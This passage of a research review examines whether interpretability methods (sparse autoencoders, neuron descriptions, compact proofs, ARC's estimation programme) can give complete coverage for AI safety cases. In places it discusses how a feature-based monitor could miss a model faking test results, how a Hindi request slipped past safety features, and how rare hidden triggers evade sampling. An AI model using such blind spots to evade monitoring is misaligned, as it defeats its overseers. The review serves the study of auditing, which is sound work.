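A dictionary can therefore omit some features and combine others into a single entry, so "every feature" doesn't refer to a definite set. An auditor who has checked San Francisco may have checked one feature or eleven, depending on the dictionary. A safety case that reports "100% of features reviewed" would have to say which dictionary supplied the features.

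With real models, nobody can say which of two conflicting dictionaries is right. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by making artificial activations from 3,200 features they chose themselves. They represented the features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and tested four sparse autoencoder designs. They gave each design the correct number of dictionary entries and the correct number of active entries, information that isn't available for a real model.

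When all the features were equally common, the TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of entries for each token, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none. BatchTopK, for example, closely matched 3 of the 3,200 features. Yet those 3 features accounted for about 67% of the variance in the activations, which researchers would usually consider a fairly good reconstruction.

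Korznikov and colleagues then made some features much rarer than others, as seems to be the case in real models. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other designs 7% to 9%, although the reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variance. Nearly all the features the autoencoders found were among the most common, as with the chemical elements and cities in Claude 3 Sonnet. Each feature in these experiments switched on independently of the others. Real features are correlated, which Korznikov and colleagues expect to make recovery harder.

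These results count against using reconstruction quality as evidence of completeness. A dictionary can reproduce most of the activations and still miss over 90% of the features, even when the features exist and are directions.

### Entries that stay silent

A dictionary's entry for harmful requests may be inactive on many harmful requests, even if every text that activates it is a harmful request. Nobody would discover the missed requests by reading the examples that activate the entry.

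One known cause is feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) explains it using mathematics and algebra. Every text about algebra is also about mathematics, so a dictionary with an entry for each should use both on such a text. But training favors using as few entries as possible. If the algebra entry's direction shifts to include the mathematics component, that entry can represent an algebra text on its own. The mathematics entry then stays inactive on algebra and represents only the rest of mathematics.

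The same could happen to an entry labelled "deceiving the user". If the dictionary also has an entry for faking test results, the general entry might be inactive whenever the model fakes them, and a monitor that checked only the general entry would miss the deception.

Tian and colleagues measured how often entries fail in this way, whatever the cause. They collected 15 texts that activated an entry and asked a language model to write ten more like them. The entry's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts that activate it. They measured sensitivity in a dictionary with a million entries for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google.

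Most entries did well, but of the 1,347 with clear meanings, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that were active on at most a fifth. To check that the new texts were fair, raters compared 62 texts that had failed to activate their entries with examples that had succeeded. They rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of genuine activating texts judged in the same way.

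Eighty-two out of 1,347 is 6%, which might be acceptable for some purposes, but it describes only the more common and more consistent entries in the dictionary. Tian and colleagues started with 10,000 entries and could test only 2,061, after excluding those too rare to supply 15 examples and those that often stopped responding when the examples were shortened. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries got wider, in all seven designs they compared. An auditor who wants rarer features needs a wider dictionary, whose entries will be less reliable on average.

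In a small experiment, independent researcher Mohamed Bal found dictionary entries that aligned closely with features but never responded to them. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a toy network that represented 22 features in eight dimensions, then trained two sparse autoencoders on it, one good and one deliberately poor. Researchers usually count a feature as recovered if one of the dictionary's entries points along nearly the same line. By that standard, the good dictionary recovered all 22 features, but the matching entries for two of them were inactive on all 500 samples that contained the feature. The poor dictionary recovered 18 features, three of which had inactive entries.

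Bal's abstract gives a much higher figure for a poor dictionary, 77%. That number comes from an earlier run and includes features whose best match was too weak to count as recovered, so 3 out of 18 is the better estimate.

Bal traced all these failures to features stored in opposite directions. A network with more features than dimensions can store two features as (1, 0) and (−1, 0), as the small networks of Elhage and colleagues did. A dictionary may then learn a single entry, (1, 0), for both. The first feature gives this entry a score of 1 and activates it. The second gives it a score of −1, which the autoencoder sets to zero. The usual test ignores the sign, so it counts both features as recovered.

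Researchers could catch this fault by checking the sign. Bal also argues more generally that an entry's direction and its activity are different things, and that an audit has to test the one it relies on. The silent entries were useless for monitoring, but when Bal pushed one of them in the negative direction, the missing feature's output rose about 310 times as much as the average output of the others. An auditor who had tested only whether the entry could change the network's behaviour would have missed the fault.

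Bal also tried the method on a published dictionary for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts with sample sentences for each. Even with a lower standard, only seven concepts had a reasonable match, and one of the seven matching entries was inactive when its concept was present. Seven matches are far too few to estimate how often this happens in real models.

### What a high score can establish

Good dictionaries usually do well on several standard tests of dictionary quality. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether bad dictionaries do well too. They trained ordinary sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, along with three weakened versions in which some parts were random. In the first, the dictionary's directions were random and fixed throughout training. In the second, the directions could move, but only near their random starting points. In the third, the encoder's directions were random and fixed,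 so chance largely determined which texts activated each entry.

The version whose directions could move a little scored nearly as well as an ordinary dictionary:

| Test | Ordinary dictionary | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of entries | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising a concept from one entry | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

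In the interpretability test, one language model describes a dictionary entry based on the texts that activate it most strongly, and another uses the description to predict which of 100 texts activate the entry. Random guessing would score 0.50. In the editing test, researchers try to make the model say, for example, that Paris is in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

"Near random" overstates how random this version is. Each direction could differ from its starting point by up to 37 degrees, which leaves up to 36% of its squared length free to change in training. The versions with fully fixed parts did worse on most of the tests, so training clearly helps. They explained about 60% of the variance and scored about 0.6 for editing, and when the encoder was fixed, only about 30% of entries were reasonably interpretable. Still, fixed random directions matched the ordinary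 dictionary at recognising concepts, with both scoring 0.70 in one comparison. With more than 70,000 entries to choose from, some will match a given concept by luck.

Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general. In a safety case, a good test score is weak evidence unless the developer also reports how a deliberately weakened dictionary scores on the same test.

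Another group has tried to give dictionaries a mathematical guarantee. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replace the activations at one layer with a dictionary's reconstructions and use the result to put an upper limit on the original model's average loss. First they run a calibration sample through the dictionary and note which entries are ever active. They call this set the pool. Then they take *N* new sequences of text and apply the following bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

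*R* ≤ *P* + *G* + Δ*m* + Δ(2√(ln(3/δ)/2*N*) + √(ln(6/δ)/2*N*))

- *R* is the original model's true average loss on text of this kind.
- *P* is the measured loss when the model runs on reconstructions that use only entries in the pool.
- *G* is the average change in loss, in either direction, when reconstructions replace the real activations.
- *m* is the share of new sequences that need an entry outside the pool.
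- Δ is the width of the range in which the loss can fall.

The last term allows for bad luck in drawing the sample. The bound holds only if the sequences are drawn independently from the population it describes, and the model and dictionary are fixed before the draw. The loss must also have a maximum, so Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal mix the model's predictions with random guessing, using equal parts in their experiments.

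Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal applied the method to Llama 3 8B and a sample of English web text. Near the end of the model, at layer 30 of 32, the four terms were about 6.2, 0.9, 0.05 and 0.75 bits, for a bound of 7.9 bits. Guessing uniformly among all possible tokens would give 17 bits, so this bound is informative. But at layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 the first three terms alone came to more than 17 bits, so no further testing could have produced a useful bound. At layer 8, the model running on reconstructions almost never chose the same next token as the original. They applied their own rule for keeping entries to dictionaries that others had trained, which may partly explain these poor results.

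Readers of a safety case could easily misread this certificate. Testing the model directly, without the dictionary, gives a tighter bound on its loss, 5.5 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge this and explain that they want to find out whether the reconstructions preserve enough of the model's predictions to support any bound at all. They exclude the question of what the dictionary entries mean. The certificate also bounds only the average loss, which rare misbehaviour hardly affects. If the model behaved completely differently on one sequence in 100,000, its average loss would change by less than 0.0002 bits.

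One side result may be more useful to auditors than the certificate. With a calibration sample of 280,000 tokens, the pool contained 97.8% of the dictionary's 131,072 entries, but about 25% of new sequences needed an entry from the remaining 2.2%. With eight times as much calibration text, the pool grew to 99.7% of the entries, and the share of sequences that needed an entry outside it fell to 0.3%. An auditor who had read only the entries in the first pool could truthfully report 98% coverage of the dictionary and still find an unread entry in about one in four new sequences.

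### Safety features in four domains

If researchers can't list every feature in a model, they can try to list every feature on one topic. The largest published attempt is *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba and several universities. It catalogues 1,758 features related to pornography, politics, violence and terror in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model.

To find them, the researchers wrote 10,000 pairs of queries. One query in each pair contained a sensitive concept, and the other was as similar as possible without it. They kept an entry if it was active on enough of the queries with the concept and on few enough of the others. A language model then wrote a description of each entry, and a second step tested how well each description predicted where its entry would be active.

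The number of features depends heavily on a setting that the researchers choose. They trained several dictionaries on the same layer of the same model, each with 20,480 entries, and varied only how many entries could be active at once:

| Entries active at once | Reconstruction error | Safety features found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
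| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

The most accurate dictionary contained no safety features by Weng and colleagues' criteria. They chose the setting with 200 active entries because it produced the most features and the most detailed ones. That is sensible for building a useful catalogue, but it means that 1,758 can't be read as the number of safety features in the model, and there is no total from which to calculate a percentage.

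The catalogue also doesn't cover everything in its own four domains. Weng and colleagues examined three features that tracked pornographic websites, and asked the model what each of 20 such sites was for. The model confidently identified OnlyFans as hosting adult content, but the three features were barely active when it processed the address. Either the model was using features the researchers hadn't examined, or its internal link between the site and explicit content was weak.

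Language also made a difference. When a user asked in English about selling a child for sex, features for trafficking and sexual exploitation were active and the model refused. When the same request was in Hindi, those features were much weaker or inactive, and the model gave a harmful answer. A reviewer who tested the catalogue only in English would have thought it covered this hazard.

Weng and colleagues say the catalogue leaves out hazards including privacy leaks, self-replication and deceptive alignment. They also say most of their evidence is correlational, though they changed a few features and saw the model's behaviour shift as expected. Covering more hazards would take more query pairs. That may be manageable for pornography, where there is plenty of text to learn from, but it is hard to write thousands of realistic queries that would reveal a model's intention to deceive its developers.

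The coverage of a catalogue like this needs to be measured against something better than the dictionary it came from. One option is a set of harmful requests, in several languages, that played no part in selecting the features. Reviewers could report the share of these requests that activate at least one catalogued feature. The result would be a sampled claim about inputs, and it would apply only to the hazards and languages they sampled.

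## Whether every neuron can be explained

The number of neurons in a model is fixed, whereas researchers choose how many entries a feature dictionary has. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has 36 layers with 12,288 neurons each, or 442,368 in all, and any two auditors who list them will produce the same list. Auditors can therefore report exactly what percentage of the neurons they have examined.

Researchers can test every neuron in a model. For the *Neuron Persona Library*, experimenters pushed each neuron's activation in Qwen3-8B up and then down, one neuron at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI. For example, it answered "I am a smallpox virus" when they pushed up neuron 271 of layer 7. The experiment used only one prompt, and the library's notes warn that a neuron may act differently on others.

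A list of neurons also leaves out much of the model. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, have no neurons in this sense. Layers pass information through the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that a well-trained model near its full capacity probably has something like superposition in the residual stream but not in its neurons, partly because overlap everywhere would cause too much interference. If that is right, auditors could find every neuron readable and still struggle to read the residual stream.

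### From almost none to nine in ten

In 2023 few researchers expected to interpret neurons directly. Anthropic's researchers wrote that year that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding". The median neuron in the small model they studied scored 0 out of 14 on their rubric, and a project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. But in January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons were as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, and they used neurons to trace which parts of a model cause a behaviour.

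Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further in October 2026. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that much of the field, including Cammarata, had misread the evidence for tangled neurons. The most famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese press report on the essay, Cammarata now thinks this neuron responds to a sharp, flaring V shape. Fox faces and some flames also activate it, while rounded shapes suppress it.

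Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata trained a version with a more modern architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and judged 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easily interpretable. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. In the smaller ones, one neuron might respond to cars in general, while a larger model had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

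In a more extreme test that DeepTech describes, Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the model. Neurons that responded to broader patterns, such as continuous curves and closed loops, replaced those that had responded to curves at particular angles. If a crowded network packs unrelated things into the same neurons, this layer should have done so. These are good reasons to doubt the old account of InceptionV1, but safety cases mostly concern language models.

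There the main evidence is a set of preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. A neuron in this model can output a positive or a negative number, and Cammarata calls the two signs its poles, since each may have a different job. The audits led to these estimates:

- About 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots.
- About 7% have two related jobs.
- Cammarata's team does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

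Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, which makes about 1.64 million neurons and, at two poles per neuron, 3.28 million poles. If two to four percent of the poles are obscure, that is between 66,000 and 131,000 poles. They belong to between 33,000 and 131,000 neurons, depending on how often both poles of a neuron are obscure.

These shares are estimates from samples, which Cammarata presents as a rough guide. They depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation the auditor is willing to examine. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. In some small sets that Cammarata studied more closely, about 97% of neurons showed no arbitrary mixtures in their strong activations.

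If auditors drew 1,000 of the model's poles at random and understood all of them, they could be 95% confident that they would fail to understand fewer than 0.3% of all its poles, but that could still leave about 9,800 they didn't understand. If a hidden behaviour depended on six particular neurons, a random sample of 1,000 neurons would have only about a 0.4% chance of including any of them.

A neuron with "one main job" can also respond to other things. Cammarata thinks most of the apparent mixing comes from neurons that develop related offshoots during training, a process Cammarata calls recursive generalisation. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history explains the neuron's behaviour, but an auditor who had labelled it "the letters iy" would not have predicted its response to the full phrase. An auditor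 looking for rare dangers therefore has to examine offshoots as well as main jobs.

### Testing a neuron's description

Goodfire followed the essay in November 2026 with a technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, in which Tigges, Kowal and colleagues examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Many of the neurons in this mixture-of-experts model sit in separate blocks called experts, and a router sends each token through only a few of these blocks.

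The researchers first tested how much weak activations matter by keeping only the strongest 7.8% of each token's activations in the chosen experts and setting the rest to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. They concluded that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

As with the GPT-4 dictionary, a small rise in loss may correspond to a large cut in training compute. An average over text also can't rule out a rare situation in which many weak activations combine to produce an important decision. An auditor who ignored weak activations would need separate evidence about such situations.

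Next, Tigges and colleagues asked what each neuron is for. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped these small circuits into "modes", each representing a different role for the neuron. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. This approach can distinguish a neuron that responds to two unrelated words for one purpose from one that has two roles. A list of the texts that activate a neuron may not show this difference.

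AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. A good description should let someone who has never seen the neuron predict what it will do, so Tigges and colleagues gave the descriptions to another model and tested its predictions. The model could distinguish passages where a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy.

Random text makes it fairly easy for a judge to predict whether a neuron fires, even from an incomplete explanation. A judge told that a neuron responds to Colorado can rule out a recipe or a football report without knowing whether the neuron also responds to Utah. A judge with 95% accuracy can also raise many false alarms if the neuron rarely fires. Suppose the neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time whether or not it fires. In 1,000 passages, the judge would flag about 50 in which the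 neuron didn't fire, along with the one in which it did.

DeepTech reports that Cammarata's team had tried a harder comparison on 200 randomly chosen neurons. Working from the descriptions, agents wrote texts that should activate each neuron and texts with similar meanings that shouldn't. Among the descriptions the team could evaluate, 76% of the texts meant to activate a neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the texts that weren't. The descriptions therefore do predict activation on new text, but they were wrong about roughly a quarter of the texts they predicted would produce a strong response.

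Tigges and colleagues also tested how well a neuron's description predicts the strength of its activity. Removing a neuron makes the model's predictions worse. The researchers replaced the missing activations with values that a model had guessed, token by token, from the description. In the range where the neuron was highly active, this reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. The description didn't capture the remaining 27% even there, and the test provides little evidence about weaker activity.

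The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that makes this possible has captured something that drives the neuron, but it may omit something else that also does. Tigges and colleagues give the example of a neuron for Colorado with a rare "Tornado" mode, which an auditor could easily miss by reading only a sample of the neuron's strong activations.

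Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they have several unrelated functions. *DUNE* (2026), a paper on splitting such neurons into simpler parts, gives three examples from a small Gemma model with 270 million parameters. One responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, yet it scored 0.93 on an automated test of interpretability. Three examples can't show how common such neurons are, but this one is a reason not to treat a high score as proof that a neuron has only one function.

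### What a neuron adds to the output

Most descriptions start from the texts that activate a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what the neuron contributes. An active neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, so its effect lies along the same line whatever caused it to fire.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, because the answers are John the Ripper and John the apostle. The neuron has a single function when judged by its effect on the output, although it seems to have two unrelated ones if we look only at its inputs.

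Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were more spread out, so the researchers usually had to change many neurons before the model got one wrong. But the neurons involved generally represented something related to the fact, so a reader could still make sense of them.

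This weakens the argument that neurons are hopelessly mixed. But if 10,000 neurons contributed to a prediction and 1% of them mixed concepts, there would still be 100 mixed contributions on a single token. The sample also can't rule out that some of the mixtures matter for safety.

The "John" neuron also shows that a catalogue with an entry for every neuron can still be incomplete. By 2024, researchers had automatically generated a description for each of the 458,752 neurons in this version of Llama, but the one for the "John" neuron doesn't mention John.

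A description of the output alone would have the opposite weakness, since it would leave out when the neuron acts. A neuron that makes "yes" more likely is harmless in a quiz, but it may not be when an AI agent is deciding whether to approve a payment. An auditor needs to know both what activates the neuron and what it then does. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons described in this way can help auditors find hidden behaviours.

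### More neurons at work in larger models

Cammarata's essay drew praise and a lot of criticism. A news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), describes some of the criticism. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

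Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% may measure different things, so the apparent conflict between them may not be real. A researcher can know the main function of most neurons in a model without being able to explain how those neurons together produce a particular answer. Similarly, someone could know what each employee of a large company does without being able to explain why the company bought a rival.

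A more specific objection is that Goodfire's sparsity figures come from a single model and may not hold at other scales. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test allowed each model the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons it had to keep on each token.

The share of neurons needed fell as models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, it went from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed still rose about twentyfold. The same thing happened to varying degrees in all four families of dense models, which are models without separate experts:

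| Family | Range of model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

inneratom-ai also recounted the neurons in Goodfire's own model. The original test had left untouched one expert that processes every token. With that expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, where the original figure was 7.8%. A more efficient selection, which ranks all the active neurons together, needs 12% for the same rise in loss.

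A larger model may use more neurons that each have a clear job, so these numbers don't show that individual neurons are hard to describe. inneratom-ai plans a separate study of the 90% claim. The numbers matter more to an auditor who wants to know how neurons work together, because the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token form about 41 billion pairs.

The same study gives a reason to doubt that neurons in mixture-of-experts models are as selective as they look. If the router sends mostly computer code to one expert, the neurons there will seem to respond only to certain kinds of code, because they rarely receive anything else. In two such models, inneratom-ai ignored the router and grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those two models therefore came from the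 sorting. Nobody has yet run this check on the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being routed.

### Neurons that work in groups

Goodfire's researchers have also looked for groups of neurons that work together. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran 10 million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and recorded which neurons most influenced each prediction. They then grouped neurons that were influential on the same prompts more often than expected by chance, and tested the groups on another 10 million prompts.

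One group of six neurons makes words that start with a vowel more likely after "an". Given "Diagnostic services play an", the model continues with "essential", but without the six neurons it continues with "crucial". On a random set of prompts ending in "an", removing the group changed the probability of the model's first choice, which had averaged 0.57, by an average of 0.42. The six neurons are also nearly enough on their own. The same six layers contain 86,016 neurons in total, and the researchers removed all of them except the group and four others that are active on a large share of prompts. This changed the probability by only 0.08.

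Removing any one of the six neurons has almost no effect, because the others compensate. An auditor who switched off every neuron in the model, one at a time, would have run an exhaustive test and could still conclude that none of these six matters. If a dangerous behaviour had the same kind of redundancy, the test would miss it too.

Small groups of neurons explain only a small part of the model's behaviour so far. For 10.3% of the new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons accounted for what at least one layer contributed to the prediction. Shilov and colleagues count these prompts as explained, though the explanation may cover only one of the model's 32 layers. When they required at least twelve layers, the figure fell to 3.3%. Some of the remaining prompts may depend on small groups that the method missed, and others may involve too many neurons for any small group to explain.

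### Explanations and the prompts behind them

The prompts in that study came from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, along with a smaller curated set. They include few of the situations that worry safety reviewers. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes a similar point about Goodfire's work on single neurons. Researchers took up interpretability partly to predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so it is not enough for an explanation to work on familiar text. The post suggests testing explanations on gibberish, patterns the model has to learn within the prompt, system prompts and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards).

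The choice of prompts can change how a neuron is interpreted, even within a narrow subject. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) measured how neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a small code-writing model, respond to elements of Python. To find neurons for the "for" loop, he took each neuron's average activation on programs where "for" begins a loop and subtracted its average on programs where the word has another role, such as part of a comment. He expressed the difference in units of the neuron's usual variation.

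A program generator wrote the surrounding code, choosing names, nesting and length at the rates found in a large public collection. Wilam generated two sets of programs this way to see how much the readings changed by chance. He then reweighted the results to represent a different mixture of surrounding code. The model and the Python elements stayed the same, but the readings moved by a median of 2.34 times the difference between the two original sets.

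Wilam concludes that a description of a neuron should specify the population of prompts it covers. In this case, the population is short Python programs with a median length of 55 tokens. To make a claim about every neuron in a chat assistant, a developer would have to name a population that includes the strange and hostile prompts the assistant will receive, and show that the descriptions still hold for that population.

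## Proofs and mechanistic estimates that cover every input

Researchers can vouch for a neuron's description only on the kinds of prompts they used to check it. Another line of work tries to draw conclusions about all possible inputs from a network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, without running the network on each input. Some of this work produces proofs, which can guarantee, for example, that a network handles at least 95% of its possible inputs correctly. Other work produces estimates, which can be wrong but may be feasible for much larger networks.

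### Proving that a network finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small networks on a task called max-of-K. Each network read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. The networks were transformers, the design behind language models, with a single attention layer and no MLP neurons. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

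There are 64⁴ possible lists of four numbers, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can try them all. Doing so proves a network's exact accuracy, but it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations per network, and adding a fifth number to each list would multiply the number of lists by 64.

To find a shorter proof, the researchers first worked out how the networks do the task. The attention layer gives each number in the list a weight, then adds up the numbers' contributions in proportion to their weights. In these networks, a number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it, so 40 gets about 41 times the weight of 37. The layer mostly copies the number with the most weight, and the order of the list has little effect.

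This knowledge makes it unnecessary to check every list. On the list 17, 5, 40, 23, for example, the network will be wrong only if the other numbers together pull the output away from 40. Because the layer computes a weighted average, a mixture of 17 and 5 can't pull harder than the worse of the two alone. Gross and colleagues proved that a network is right on the original list if it is right on all the simpler lists that keep the 40 and the final 23 and use at most one other number from the original, such as 17, 17, 40, 23 and 5, 5, 40, 23. Fewer than 90,000 combinations of a largest number, a final number and one other number cover all 16.8 million lists.

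The resulting proof has two parts. The first is a theorem that a certain calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network with this design, which people only have to write once. The second is a record of running that calculation on one network's weights. The calculation took about 34 million operations, roughly four million times fewer than trying every list, and the accuracy it guaranteed averaged 95.3% across the 151 networks.

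### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

The researchers shortened the proof further by treating all numbers well below the largest as a single worst case. They tried 102 proof strategies in all, and the shorter ones guaranteed less:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
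| Group the small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without an adjustment for shared variables | 2 million | 34.9% |

The guarantees fall because a proof that skips a calculation has to assume the worst about its result. Suppose two parts of a network add to the score of the right answer, and both depend on the same number in the list. For some values of that number they add 0 and 10, and for others 10 and 0, so the total is always 10. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gives 0 for both, so it can only guarantee a total of at least 0. But a researcher who knows that the second part depends almost entirely on the shared number can add that part's average for each value to the first part before taking the worst case, which recovers the 10. An adjustment of this kind raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

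A better understanding of the network therefore gives a better guarantee for about the same computing. Gross and colleagues also found that proofs of the same length gave stronger guarantees for networks that more closely fitted the simple account of attention. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test of any explanation of a network's mechanism. If two auditors explained the same behaviour differently, they could turn both explanations into proofs and prefer the one that guaranteed more with less computing. This is a stricter test than asking a language model whether a description fits some examples, because a mistaken explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false.

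A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy still leaves about 790,000 lists on which the network might be wrong, although the average network is wrong on only about 13,000. The method also needs a formal definition of success, which exists for "outputs the largest number" but which nobody has written for "doesn't deceive the user".

The bigger obstacle for large models is that small, patternless errors add up. The attention weights come from multiplying several matrices. Gross and colleagues could replace the product with a much simpler matrix and lose little. When they simplified each matrix separately, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. This made the error they allowed for orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless.

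Suppose 10,000 parts of a model each contribute an unexplained error of 0.01 in either direction. If the errors all go in the same direction, they add up to 100. If their directions are unrelated, the total will usually be around 1. A proof has to allow for 100 unless someone can show that the errors don't line up, and the researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation for why they don't. The networks they studied had only one layer, while a language model has dozens, with MLP neurons and other components that these proofs didn't have to handle.

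### Presuming independence

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about the typical case. ARC, the non-profit that funded their project, has made this idea its main research programme. The programme relies on the presumption of independence, treating quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a small example of how this works and how it can fail. Three coin flips, *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, each come up 0 or 1. A circuit outputs 1 if *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both 1 and *x*₂ and *x*₃ are both 1. Each pair has a 1/4 chance of both flips being 1, so presuming that the pairs are independent gives a 1/16 chance that the circuit outputs 1. The correct probability is 1/8, because *x*₂ belongs to both pairs. The calculation can account for the shared flip once someone points it out.

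An estimate of this kind guarantees nothing about the particular network, but it doesn't have to assume that every small error pushes in the same direction. ARC accepts that its presumptions will sometimes be wrong, but it conjectures that there is a reason whenever one fails, and that taking the reason into account will correct the estimate.

The potential gain is largest for rare events. Suppose a second program reads a model's outputs and flags a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. If, as ARC assumes, each condition holds for one input in a million and the three are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is (10⁻⁶)³, or 10⁻¹⁸. Roughly estimating the probability of each condition takes about a million samples, so three million are enough for all three. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe by counting catastrophes would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

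This estimate depends almost entirely on the three conditions being independent. A trigger present in one input in a billion could make all three true at once. It would barely change how often each condition holds, but it would make a catastrophe a billion times more likely than estimated. Three million samples would have a 99.7% chance of missing the trigger. The estimate is therefore only as good as the evidence from inside the model that no such trigger exists. ARC wants its methods to detect this kind of coordination between a model's parts.

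### The matching sampling principle

ARC has turned its aim into a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. For any network architecture, it holds that there is an estimator *G* that works for every possible setting of the weights, provided that someone supplies a suitable explanation of the network. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights but no longer. For any tolerance ε, three conditions must hold:

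- **Runtime:** *G* takes at most about 1/ε² times as long as one run of the network.
- **Error:** E*c*[(*G* − E*x*[*M*(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² × E*c*[Var*x*(*M*(*c*, *x*))]
- **Method:** *G* is mechanistic.

Here *M*(*c*, *x*) is the network's output, and E*x* and Var*x* are its average and variance over random inputs *x*. The context *c* is a second input, so the average that *G* estimates depends on *c*. Without *c*, the explanation could state the network's average output and *G* could copy it. Because the explanation must be ready before *c* is drawn at random, it has to contain information that helps *G* estimate the average for different values of *c*.

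Random sampling satisfies the first two conditions. For ε = 0.01, this means running the network 10,000 times and averaging the results, which gives an expected squared error of 1/10,000 of the variance. ARC conjectures that a mechanistic method can always do as well in about the same time.

One of ARC's examples is a circuit with 100 yes-or-no inputs. A simple calculation suggests that it outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs, whereas a mechanistic method needs an explanation for it. One possible explanation is that some parts of the circuit share inputs, as in the coin example. Another is that only the first ten inputs matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on about 502 of their 1,024 combinations. There may be no deeper reason for the 502, but once an explanation identifies the ten inputs, the estimator can check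 all 1,024 combinations, which is quicker than taking 10,000 samples.

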